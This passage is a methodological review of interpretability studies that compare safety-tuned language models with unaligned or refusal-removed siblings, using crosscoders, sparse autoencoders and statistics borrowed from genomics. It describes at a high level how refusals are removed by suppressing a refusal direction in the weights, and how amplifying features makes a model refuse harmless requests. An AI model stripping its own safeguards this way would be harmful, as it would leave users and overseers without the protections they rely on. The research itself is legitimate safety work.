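If the two models differ in ways unrelated to safety, these differences should also appear on benign prompts. A *difference in differences* subtracts the change on benign prompts from the change on harmful ones. Here is an invented example with the average activation of one neuron:

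| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Harmful minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Safety-tuned model | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Difference between models | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The raw difference on harmful prompts is 0.55. Subtracting the 0.35 on benign prompts leaves 0.20, which looks like a stronger response to harmful requests. But both values in the safety-tuned model are exactly 1.25 times those in the unaligned model. If all activations in the layer are 25% larger, the neuron has not become any more selective for harm. Logarithms of the ratios show this:

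$$\ln\frac{2.75}{2.20} - \ln\frac{1.75}{1.40} = 0.223 - 0.223 = 0.$$

Logarithms are the worse choice if the safety-tuned model instead adds 0.5 to the neuron's activation on every prompt, which gives 2.7 and 1.9. The plain difference in differences is then correctly zero, but the difference in log ratios is −0.10, which would look like a weaker response to harm. Subtraction removes a shift that adds the same amount everywhere, while ratios remove one that multiplies everything by the same factor. A researcher can find out which kind is present by plotting the activations of many neurons in one model against those in the other on neutral text.

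Log ratios can also erase a real effect. (IA)³, the tuning method Chen and colleagues used, multiplies a neuron's activation by the same factor on every prompt if the neuron's inputs stay the same. The difference in log ratios is then zero, however large the factor is. But in the example, the contrast between harmful and benign prompts that reaches later layers is 1.00 instead of 0.80, and this may be how the training increased refusals. Correcting for scale across a whole layer is therefore safer than correcting each neuron separately. A researcher can divide all activations in a layer by their typical size in that model, measured on neutral text, and then subtract as before. This also works for negative activations, which have no logarithm.

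Either method requires the unrelated changes to affect benign and harmful prompts in the same way. Recipes and math problems are poor controls for questions about weapons because they also differ in topic and tone. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are a closer match, but they may also activate the refusal mechanism. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained refused 59.6% of such questions, so subtracting its response to them would remove much of the refusal signal. Using both kinds of benign prompt would show how much the ranking depends on which kind is used.

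The subtraction also adds noise. If the changes on harmful and benign prompts each have a standard error of 0.05, their difference has a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing that to 0.05 takes twice as many prompts of each kind.

### Refusal-removed models as controls

A sibling made by removing refusals from the safety-tuned model avoids several of these problems. Yoon and colleagues chose such siblings because base models often cannot hold a coherent conversation and companies rarely release helpful-only models. Editing the weights can remove refusals without new training data, so the sibling keeps the lineage, the chat template and most of the abilities of the original model. Yoon and colleagues advise against siblings trained further after the edit to repair lost abilities, because the extra data would be another difference between the models.

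To check for side effects, Yoon and colleagues used a difference in differences. They measured the gap in performance between the two versions on ordinary tasks in each language, then subtracted the gap in English. On average, the results were 0.56 to 1.93 points from zero, depending on the model. The edit therefore did not harm some languages much more than others, which was the main concern in a study of languages. The check would miss damage that was equal in all languages, because the subtraction would cancel it out.

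In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemma model with a publicly released descendant whose refusal behavior had been removed, using the same prompts, software and settings for both. When asked to repair insecure Java code, the descendant wrote patches that compiled 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the original. The original did better on several simpler tasks, such as classifying vulnerabilities from neutrally worded requests. Removing refusals therefore accompanied both gains and losses on legitimate work, but Li, Qiu and colleagues say their comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of alignment.

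Such siblings can be useful for measuring behavior, but using them to locate refusal is circular. The person who makes the edit estimates a refusal direction and then changes the weights to suppress it. The two models therefore differ along this direction, and neurons that strongly affect it or respond to it will tend to rank high, even if the estimate was wrong. If someone suppressed a random direction instead, the comparison would point to the neurons connected with that direction. Alignment between the top neurons and the known refusal direction is therefore not independent evidence that the comparison has located refusal. A sibling with a random direction suppressed would be a useful control, because it shows how such an edit changes the ranking when it has no connection to refusal.

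The comparison can also miss parts of the refusal mechanism. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* that models refuse for different reasons and in different styles, and they study separate directions for different types of refusal. Refusal components that the edit leaves intact work much the same way in both models, so they get low change scores.

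To avoid depending on an edited model, Yoon and colleagues also trained a pair from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both models learned from the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. The control sibling then received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, while the other model received 20,000 safety examples. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the unaligned model's answer to a harmless question. The judge did so most often in English, both for the trained pair and for a larger released Qwen3 model paired with its refusal-removed version. Results for the two pairs agreed much less in the other languages. In Chinese, the rate was 16.4 points lower than in English for the trained pair, but only 1.8 points lower for the edited pair. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to the released model's extensive safety training in Chinese.

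The trained pair also has a batch effect. All 20,000 safety examples were in English, while the ordinary instructions covered all six languages. The safety-tuned model was therefore trained on more English than the other model, and neurons that respond to English might change for that reason alone.

### Refusal that exists before safety training

Using a base model as the unaligned model avoids the circularity, but base models refuse too. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the direction that controlled refusal in the chat model could also cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

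Comparing a safety-tuned model with an unaligned one subtracts whatever they share. Suppose a neuron that drives refusal has an average activation of 2.4 on harmful prompts in the base model and 3.0 in the chat model, while a neuron that formats headings rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The formatting neuron gets the higher change score, 1.0 against 0.6, even though it doesn't affect refusal. In the extreme case, if training only makes an existing refusal mechanism easier to trigger, the ranking would identify the neurons that trigger refusal but none of those that carry it out.

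How much gets lost this way varies between models. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports LLaMA 1 7B as an exception, with evidence that chat training did not simply reinforce an existing mechanism. LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the model can't have learned refusals from ChatGPT's answers. The training data of newer base models may include many such answers, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the data used for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5.

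ChatGPT's answers are probably not the only source, however. According to a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, the same model refused 100%, although many of the refusals were clumsy. A researcher who includes such a description for the chat model but not for the base model could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

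The results of Du and colleagues seem to conflict with this picture, since suppressing the base model's refusal direction in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect. Both results can be correct, because Du and colleagues transferred directions from earlier to later training stages, while Kissane and colleagues transferred them from the chat model back to the base model. The base Llama-3.1-8B rarely used refusal phrases, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect the topic. A direction estimated from a model that refuses often would be a better guide to the mechanism, even if that mechanism already existed in the base model.

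Researchers can look for safety components that both models share by comparing harmful and benign prompts within each model. Neurons that respond very differently to the two kinds of prompt in both models are candidates that a change score would miss, although some may only respond to the topic. At a minimum, a study should report how often the unaligned model refuses the prompts used for scoring.

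### Statistical correction and its side effects

Geneticists have several methods for removing batch effects after the measurements. ComBat, one of the most common, requires a list showing which sample belongs to which batch. For sample *j* in batch *i*, it models the activity of gene *k* as

$$y_{ijk} = \alpha_k + X_{ij}\beta_k + \gamma_{ik} + \delta_{ik}\,\varepsilon_{ijk},$$

where *X* encodes the study groups, γ shifts all values of the gene in that batch and δ stretches or compresses their spread. The program estimates γ and δ, pulls extreme estimates toward those of the other genes in the batch, and removes both effects from the data.

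Surrogate variable analysis looks for patterns that many genes share and that the study groups do not explain, then adds them to the statistical model as extra variables. It doesn't need a list of batches. A third approach treats any pattern that the negative controls share as unwanted. The difference in differences above uses benign prompts in a similar way.

These corrections can also create false findings. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, examined a common two-step procedure. First, a program estimates the group and batch effects together and subtracts only the batch effects. Then a researcher compares the groups in the cleaned data as if there had never been any batches. Errors in the estimated batch effects shift all samples in a batch by the same amount. If one group is more common in that batch, part of the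 error becomes a difference between groups, and the second step does not account for this uncertainty.

The size of the problem depends on how unevenly the groups are spread over the batches. If batch *i* contains *n*iA samples from group A and *n*iB from group B, the effective and nominal sample sizes for the comparison are

$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}, \qquad \nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B},$$

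where *n*A and *n*B are the totals. The second step assumes ν₀, while the data only support ν.

Suppose a researcher has twelve tuned versions of one base model from two training pipelines. The first pipeline produced one safety-tuned model and five unaligned models, and the second produced five safety-tuned models and one unaligned model. Then ν is 1.67 and ν₀ is 3, so the two-step procedure understates the variance of the group difference by a factor of 1.8. In a large collection with the same proportions, a test at p < 0.05 would flag about 14% of the neurons that don't differ between the groups. The error is worse at stricter thresholds. With the Bonferroni threshold for the 352,256 neurons of Llama-2-7B, the expected number of false positives rises from 0.05 to about 30.

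More samples do not solve the problem, because only the proportions matter. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this with random numbers in the same 1:5 and 5:1 design, where the p-values were too small with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. They also took an example from the manual of the software package that contains ComBat, replaced the real data with random numbers, followed the instructions, and again got too many small p-values.

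They then reanalyzed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug, Copaxone, with a generic version. Some batches contained only one of the two drugs. The two-step procedure yielded 2,011 genes at an FDR of 5%, while a one-step analysis that included the batch as a variable in the test yielded 11.

Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016), in *Letter to the Editor response*, defended the drug study, which Towfic and Zeskind had helped to conduct. They accepted that the two-step procedure can exaggerate significance, but objected to the figure of 11. Nygaard and colleagues had averaged the two measurements from each sample. When Towfic and colleagues kept both and modeled the correlation between them, the one-step analysis gave 1,474 differences. They see this as support for their original conclusions. But averaging two measurements of the same sample should lose little information about differences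 between samples, so an increase of more than a hundredfold suggests that the count depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and it leaves open how many genes really differ.

In a second reanalysis by Nygaard and colleagues, the count of gene probes fell from 1,003 to 377. Unequal groups can explain only a small part of this drop. One batch had 6 treated and 2 control samples, another had 3 and 4, and the third had 9 and 6. This gives a ν of 6.8 and a ν₀ of 7.2, so the variance is about 6% too low.

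ComBat's adjustment of the spread may explain some of the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* that errors in the estimated spread can make results look more or less significant than they are. They propose calculating the correlations that the first step creates between samples and using them in the second step. In unbalanced designs, these correlations can differ from gene to gene, and small studies have too little data to estimate them well.

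Nygaard and colleagues recommend including the batch in the final test or, better, spreading the groups evenly over the batches from the start. For language models, each training pipeline would have to produce both safety-tuned and unaligned models in equal proportions. A single downloaded pair lacks this overlap of model types within a pipeline. If a researcher treated thousands of prompts as samples, surrogate variable analysis would still return corrected values, but it would correct only for patterns that vary between prompts. Any constant difference between the two models would still be counted as an effect of safety training.

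## Crosscoders and features wrongly assigned to the tuned model

Neurons are already present in both models, but researchers have to train another network to find learned features, and that network can assign a feature to the wrong model. If it assigns a concept that both models share to the tuned model alone, the concept will look like a product of tuning.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

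A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Enkhbayar used on movie reviews, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder has one fixed vector per feature and adds up the vectors of the active features to reconstruct the original activations. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this idea to pairs of models in 2024 and called the result a crosscoder. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text *x* and computes a single activation *f* for each feature. Each feature *j* has two decoder vectors *d*, one per model. Minder and colleagues write the two reconstructions as

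$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}},$$

where each *b* is a constant vector. If a concept matters only to the chat model, its base vector should have a length close to zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

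Δ is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, so the base vector is at most a fifth as long as the chat vector. They call a feature "shared" if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The measure is only as good as the training that produced the vectors. The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

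$$\mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can produce false chat-only features.

### Complete shrinkage

The penalty shortens every decoder vector and can reduce a short one to zero. Suppose the concept "dangerous request" has strength 3 in the chat model's activations and strength 1 in the base model's. If the reconstruction error is half the squared difference and μ is 1, the loss for reconstructing a concept of strength *c* at strength *r* is ½(*c* − *r*)² + *r*. The loss is lowest at *r* = *c* − 1, so the crosscoder reconstructs the concept at strength 2 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm difference is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.83, which is below the chat-only cutoff.

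An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations, joined into one long vector, would be less prone to this. Its penalty depends on the joint length √(‖*d*<sup>base</sup>‖² + ‖*d*<sup>chat</sup>‖²), so it pushes a base vector toward zero less strongly as the vector gets shorter. A crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths instead, so the push stays equally strong however short the base vector becomes.

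### Latent decoupling

In the other failure, the base model's reconstruction does contain the concept, but through a different feature. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature that has an activation of 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1, which gives a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. It can also use one feature with only a chat vector and another with only a base vector, both with an activation of 2. The reconstructions are identical, and the penalty is again 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. Training therefore doesn't favor the first solution, and the second produces a "chat-only" feature for a concept that both models have.

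Splitting can even save features when the models use the same concept on partly different texts. Suppose "danger" is active in both models for texts about weapons, only in the chat model for questions about medication, and only in the base model for crime reports. An accurate description needs three features: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two, one for each model, which leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. Its "chat-only" feature is then active on weapons as well as medication, although the base model also represents danger in texts about weapons.

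### Latent scaling

To detect both failures, Minder and colleagues test how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, takes the feature's chat vector and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2.$$

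This is a regression with one coefficient. If the chat vector has length 1, the solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\cdot d_j^{\text{chat}}}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

In the simplest case, the feature is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. Then β is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature is on. Dividing β by the same coefficient for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one.

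Two versions of the ratio distinguish the two failures. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting every other feature's contribution, while the reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. In the shrinkage example, the leftover strength is 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.33 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example, the other feature accounts for the whole concept in the base model, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrinkage example fails the first condition and the decoupling example fails the second.

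### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders compared

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test for chat-specific features. They also found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts, so the models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. The other pairs overlapped more in the texts that activated them, as one would expect from decoupling.

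They then trained a second crosscoder using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of texts, about 100 per input here, instead of penalizing length. Without a length penalty, nothing pushes a useful base vector to zero. The limit on activations also discourages splitting a shared concept, because the split would use two of the roughly 100 places instead of one. In the following table, a tuned-only feature counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the earlier one.

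| Tuned model, compared with the model it came from | L1: tuned-only features | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

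Between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoders' tuned-only features were false. The share was far lower for BatchTopK on the chat models. BatchTopK found no tuned-only features for the medical and reasoning models, so there is no false share to compare.

BatchTopK also misses real differences. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its features had ratios below 0.2, but only 134 had a relative norm difference above the chat-only cutoff, so at least 167 features that look specific to the chat model weren't labeled chat-only. The method favors shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues removed this preference by selecting features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more features that passed the test.

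### Patching the features into the base model

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only features influence the model's predictions. As in their test of template markers, they ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, but this time they first added the chat vectors of a chosen set of features. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

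One test compared the upper and lower halves of the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm difference in each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the upper half reduced the divergence near the start of the answer by 50% and the lower half by 6%. The whole dictionary reduced it by 78%, so the upper half, about 2% of all features, achieved most of the reduction possible with that crosscoder. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half. Ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling instead produced an upper half that almost matched BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful features, but the relative norm difference didn't identify them.

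Both dictionaries leave a lot out. Copying only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better, over full answers, than copying the part it reconstructed. A component missing from the dictionary can't appear on any list of chat-only features, however well the list is tested. The test also used ordinary user requests, so it shows that the features matter for chat behavior in general but provides little evidence about refusal.

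### The refusal features that passed

Five of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features relate to refusal, and all five pass the test for chat-specific features, with reconstruction ratios between 0.06 and 0.25. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another activates on that remark and on stereotypes generally, but not on the bomb request. A third activates on all kinds of sensitive content.

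Minder and colleagues separately amplified the harmful-instructions and stereotype features while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature amplified, the model first declined, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. With the stereotype feature amplified, it first warned against generalizing about people. It then answered the question in both cases. The different excuses suggest that the features represent different reasons for refusing, but the example uses only one prompt and doesn't include a random feature amplified to the same degree for comparison.

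Another of the five activates after the model has refused, and 97% of its activations are on chat template markers. It is related to refusal and specific to the chat model, but it can't have caused the refusal it follows. Passing latent scaling is therefore evidence that a feature changed, but doesn't show that the feature produces the behavior.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that tuning made active on new texts, because it computes one activation per feature for both models. This matters particularly for refusal, since many base models already refuse some requests.

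### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead divided the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. For the first two groups, they fixed the other model's vector at zero. In a simulation with known concepts, this version found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

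The division also makes the number of exclusive features meaningless as evidence. A researcher who reserves 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features will get that 5% even when comparing a model with a copy of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity with a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature, amplified the feature in both models, and had a judge model rate how similar the effects were. More of the reserved features received the top score for exclusivity than did the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. But they report that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior.

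One that did was an unexpected feature for refusing copyright-related requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds, and suppressing it reduced such refusals. This shows that the feature affects refusal, but not which part of OpenAI's training produced it, because the comparison model came from DeepSeek and differed in architecture, training data and almost everything else. Preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models were less successful, so the method may work less well on the closely related pairs that most refusal studies use.

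A comparison can also find a real side effect of the tuning but miss the intended change. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a Gemma model with those of a version tuned to assume that the user is a woman. It used two methods, one of which passed the answers through a sparse autoencoder. Neither method detected the assumption, which never showed in the answers. Both instead found that the tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the tuning.

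### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers often cite a feature's clear meaning as evidence for the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much this proves by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence.

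Most features found in the random networks responded to single words or parts of words. In the trained network, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. A feature that is active on "bomb" could therefore get a good description without having anything to do with refusal. A better test is whether the feature is also active on a dangerous request that contains no alarming words, and inactive on a harmless question about bath bombs.

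In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They fixed either the feature directions or the patterns of activation at random values, or let the directions move only a little from a random start. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. In the last kind, however, the directions could still be partly learned. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction.

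Their simulation is more worrying for the search for refusal features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. BatchTopK and two other designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. A simpler design, TopK, recovered 43%. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary may miss features that respond only to them unless its training data contain many such requests. Minder and colleagues showed that BatchTopK makes fewer false assignments than L1, but not that it finds most of the features that exist.

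In their L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were also harder to interpret, so a poor interpretability score can be a useful warning that a feature has been wrongly assigned to the tuned model, though a good score is much weaker evidence that the assignment is correct.

### Retraining the dictionary

Training a dictionary involves random choices, so a second run on the same activations gives a different set of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller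 group in almost none.

Feature stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed 200, but they used a different kind of dictionary and larger models, so these figures may not apply to their crosscoder. When they retrained it twice, a broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

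Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They argue that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of underlying features, starting with the most common. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. These tests used text embedding models rather than chat models, and varied dictionary size and data rather than the seed. As in the seed studies, common features were more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%.

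Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs point in different directions but lie in much the same subspace, so an unstable feature is not necessarily noise. For example, if three orthogonal directions span a space in one dictionary, a feature in another dictionary might point equally toward all three. Its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.58, so it would count as unmatched even though it lies entirely within that space. A claim that refusal depends on a certain subspace could therefore replicate in a second run when a claim about feature 70,149 does not.

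Retraining doesn't catch every error, though. The L1 penalty, not the seed, causes complete shrinkage, so an L1 crosscoder may wrongly assign the same shared concept to the chat model in every run. Researchers need latent scaling to catch this error. They can run it on each retrained dictionary and keep only the features that recur and pass every time.

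## Training seeds and the sample size of a model comparison

Retraining a dictionary shows how much a list of features depends on chance in the dictionary's training. Training the two language models also involves random choices, and most sibling comparisons include only one training run of each model.

Chen and colleagues scored each neuron at about 40,000 token positions, from 200 prompts and one pair of models. The sample size is 40,000, 200 or 1, depending on the claim. If the claim is only that a neuron is more active in the first of these two networks than in the second, more text makes the estimate more precise. The claim that safety training makes the neuron more active is about what would happen if someone trained the model again, so the pair is a single observation no matter how much text is used.

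In statistics, the *unit of replication* is whatever counts as one observation. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called *pseudoreplication*. A researcher can get more units only by repeating the training with a new seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples.

If a developer cares only about the one model it is about to release, a single pair of models is enough to show which neurons changed, but not that the safety data changed them. A neuron that drifted upward in this run might have drifted downward with the same data in another order.

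### Seed variance and prompt variance

Suppose a researcher trains *S* pairs with different seeds and runs all of them on the same *P* prompts. For one neuron, the difference in activation between the two models of pair *s* on prompt *p* is

$$d_{sp} = \delta + u_s + v_p + w_{sp},$$

where δ is the average effect of safety training, *u* is the deviation of the pair, and *v* is the deviation of the prompt. The interaction *w* covers cases in which one pair responds unusually to one prompt. The average of all these differences has the variance

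$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SP}.$$

More prompts shrink the second and third terms but leave the first as it is.

Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds and 1 between prompts, and a negligible interaction between the two. With one pair of models and 10,000 prompts, a researcher who ignores seeds gets a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and a test statistic of 20. Including the seed term raises the standard error to √(0.04 + 0.0001), or about 0.2, and the test statistic falls to about 1. The researcher couldn't compute this larger standard error from the data, because a single pair contains no information about how much pairs vary.

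| Pairs | Prompts | Standard error | Typical test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.114 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.090 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.046 | 4.4 |

Even five pairs are too few here. The researcher has to estimate the seed variation from only five numbers, which raises the test statistic needed for significance at the 0.05 level from 1.96 to 2.78. Testing 26 pairs on one prompt each, with a different prompt for every pair, would measure the effect as precisely as testing one pair on 10,000 prompts.

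Suppose that safety training has no average effect on the neuron, which still drifts by 0.2 from run to run. A test that ignores seeds will find a significant difference in 38% of single-pair studies with 100 prompts and in 92% of those with 10,000. Using the Bonferroni threshold for Llama-2-7B only lowers the second figure to 79%. The correction accounts for the number of neurons tested, but it doesn't fix each neuron's standard error, which is wrong because the test ignores seeds.

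Few seeds also make it hard to test neurons individually. With five pairs, an ordinary t-statistic must be about 80 to pass the same Bonferroni threshold. Pooling variance estimates across neurons, as the moderated t-statistic does, would lower the required value. Testing only the average change of a set of neurons selected using another pair would also lower it.

### Cells from the same donor

Mukamel and Yu's objection about cells from the same mouse applies to single-cell studies generally, because such studies may collect thousands of cells from each of a few donors. Cells from one person share that person's genes, age and state of health, and usually the same sample preparation, so they resemble each other more than they resemble another person's cells. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, measured this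 correlation in several datasets and noted that studies rarely mentioned it.

*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. For each dataset, a laboratory had also measured the same type of purified cells in bulk, which gave an independent answer to check the methods against. The six best methods all used *pseudobulk*, which combines the cells of each donor or animal into one sample before comparing the samples. The advantage disappeared when Squair and colleagues applied the same six methods to individual cells, and also when they combined random groups of cells instead of cells from the same donor. The improvement therefore came from keeping track of the donors rather than from averaging itself.

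They also split untreated samples at random into two groups and compared the groups. Methods that treated cells as independent found hundreds of differing genes, all false positives. In simulations, adding cells increased the number of false positives and adding donors reduced it, as the variance formula predicts.

Highly active genes were the most likely to be falsely reported as different. In one dataset, the laboratory had added the same amount of synthetic RNA to every cell, so none of it could differ between the groups. The cell-level methods still reported many of the abundant synthetic molecules as different. Squair and colleagues traced this to variation between donors, which the cell-level methods underestimated most for highly active genes. Neurons with large activations could likewise produce false findings in a model comparison if they also vary more between training runs.

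A laboratory test on injured mouse spinal cords supported the statistics. Squair and colleagues used a separate technique, which makes RNA visible in tissue, to check 19 genes that only one of the two methods had reported. The technique confirmed five of the six genes from the pseudobulk method and three of the 13 from the cell-level method.

The largest drop in the number of genes comes from the first single-cell study of Alzheimer's disease (Mathys et al., 2019). It covered about 80,000 cells from 48 people, half of whom had signs of the disease in their brains. Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, reanalyzed the data with the person as the unit of analysis.

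| Analysis | Genes reported |
|---|---|
| Each cell as an independent sample | 14,274 |
| Cell-level test combined with a patient-level model, as published | 1,031 |
| Pseudobulk, same processed data | 26 |
| Pseudobulk, data processed again with stricter quality control | 16 |

Mathys and colleagues used a second analysis to narrow their list from 14,274 genes to 1,031. The fairer comparison for Murphy and colleagues' 26 genes is with the 1,031, a reduction by a factor of about 40. Murphy and colleagues emphasize the comparison with 14,274, which gives a factor of 549.

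The two analyses gave similar estimates of the changes, with a correlation of 0.87 across the genes that the cell-level test had found significant. They differed mostly in how certain the estimates were. In the cell-level analysis, the number of genes reported for each cell type closely followed the number of cells of that type. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled the patients' labels, the cell-level test still found many genes, and again found more in the more common cell types.

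The shorter lists may also be wrong. Only two genes, *NAMPT* and *PTPRG* in microglia, appear for the same cell type in both the list of 26 and the list of 16. Using the correct unit removed the false certainty, but the results still depended heavily on how the researchers cleaned the data. Pseudobulk may also have missed real differences, and Murphy and colleagues suggest combining several studies to find them.

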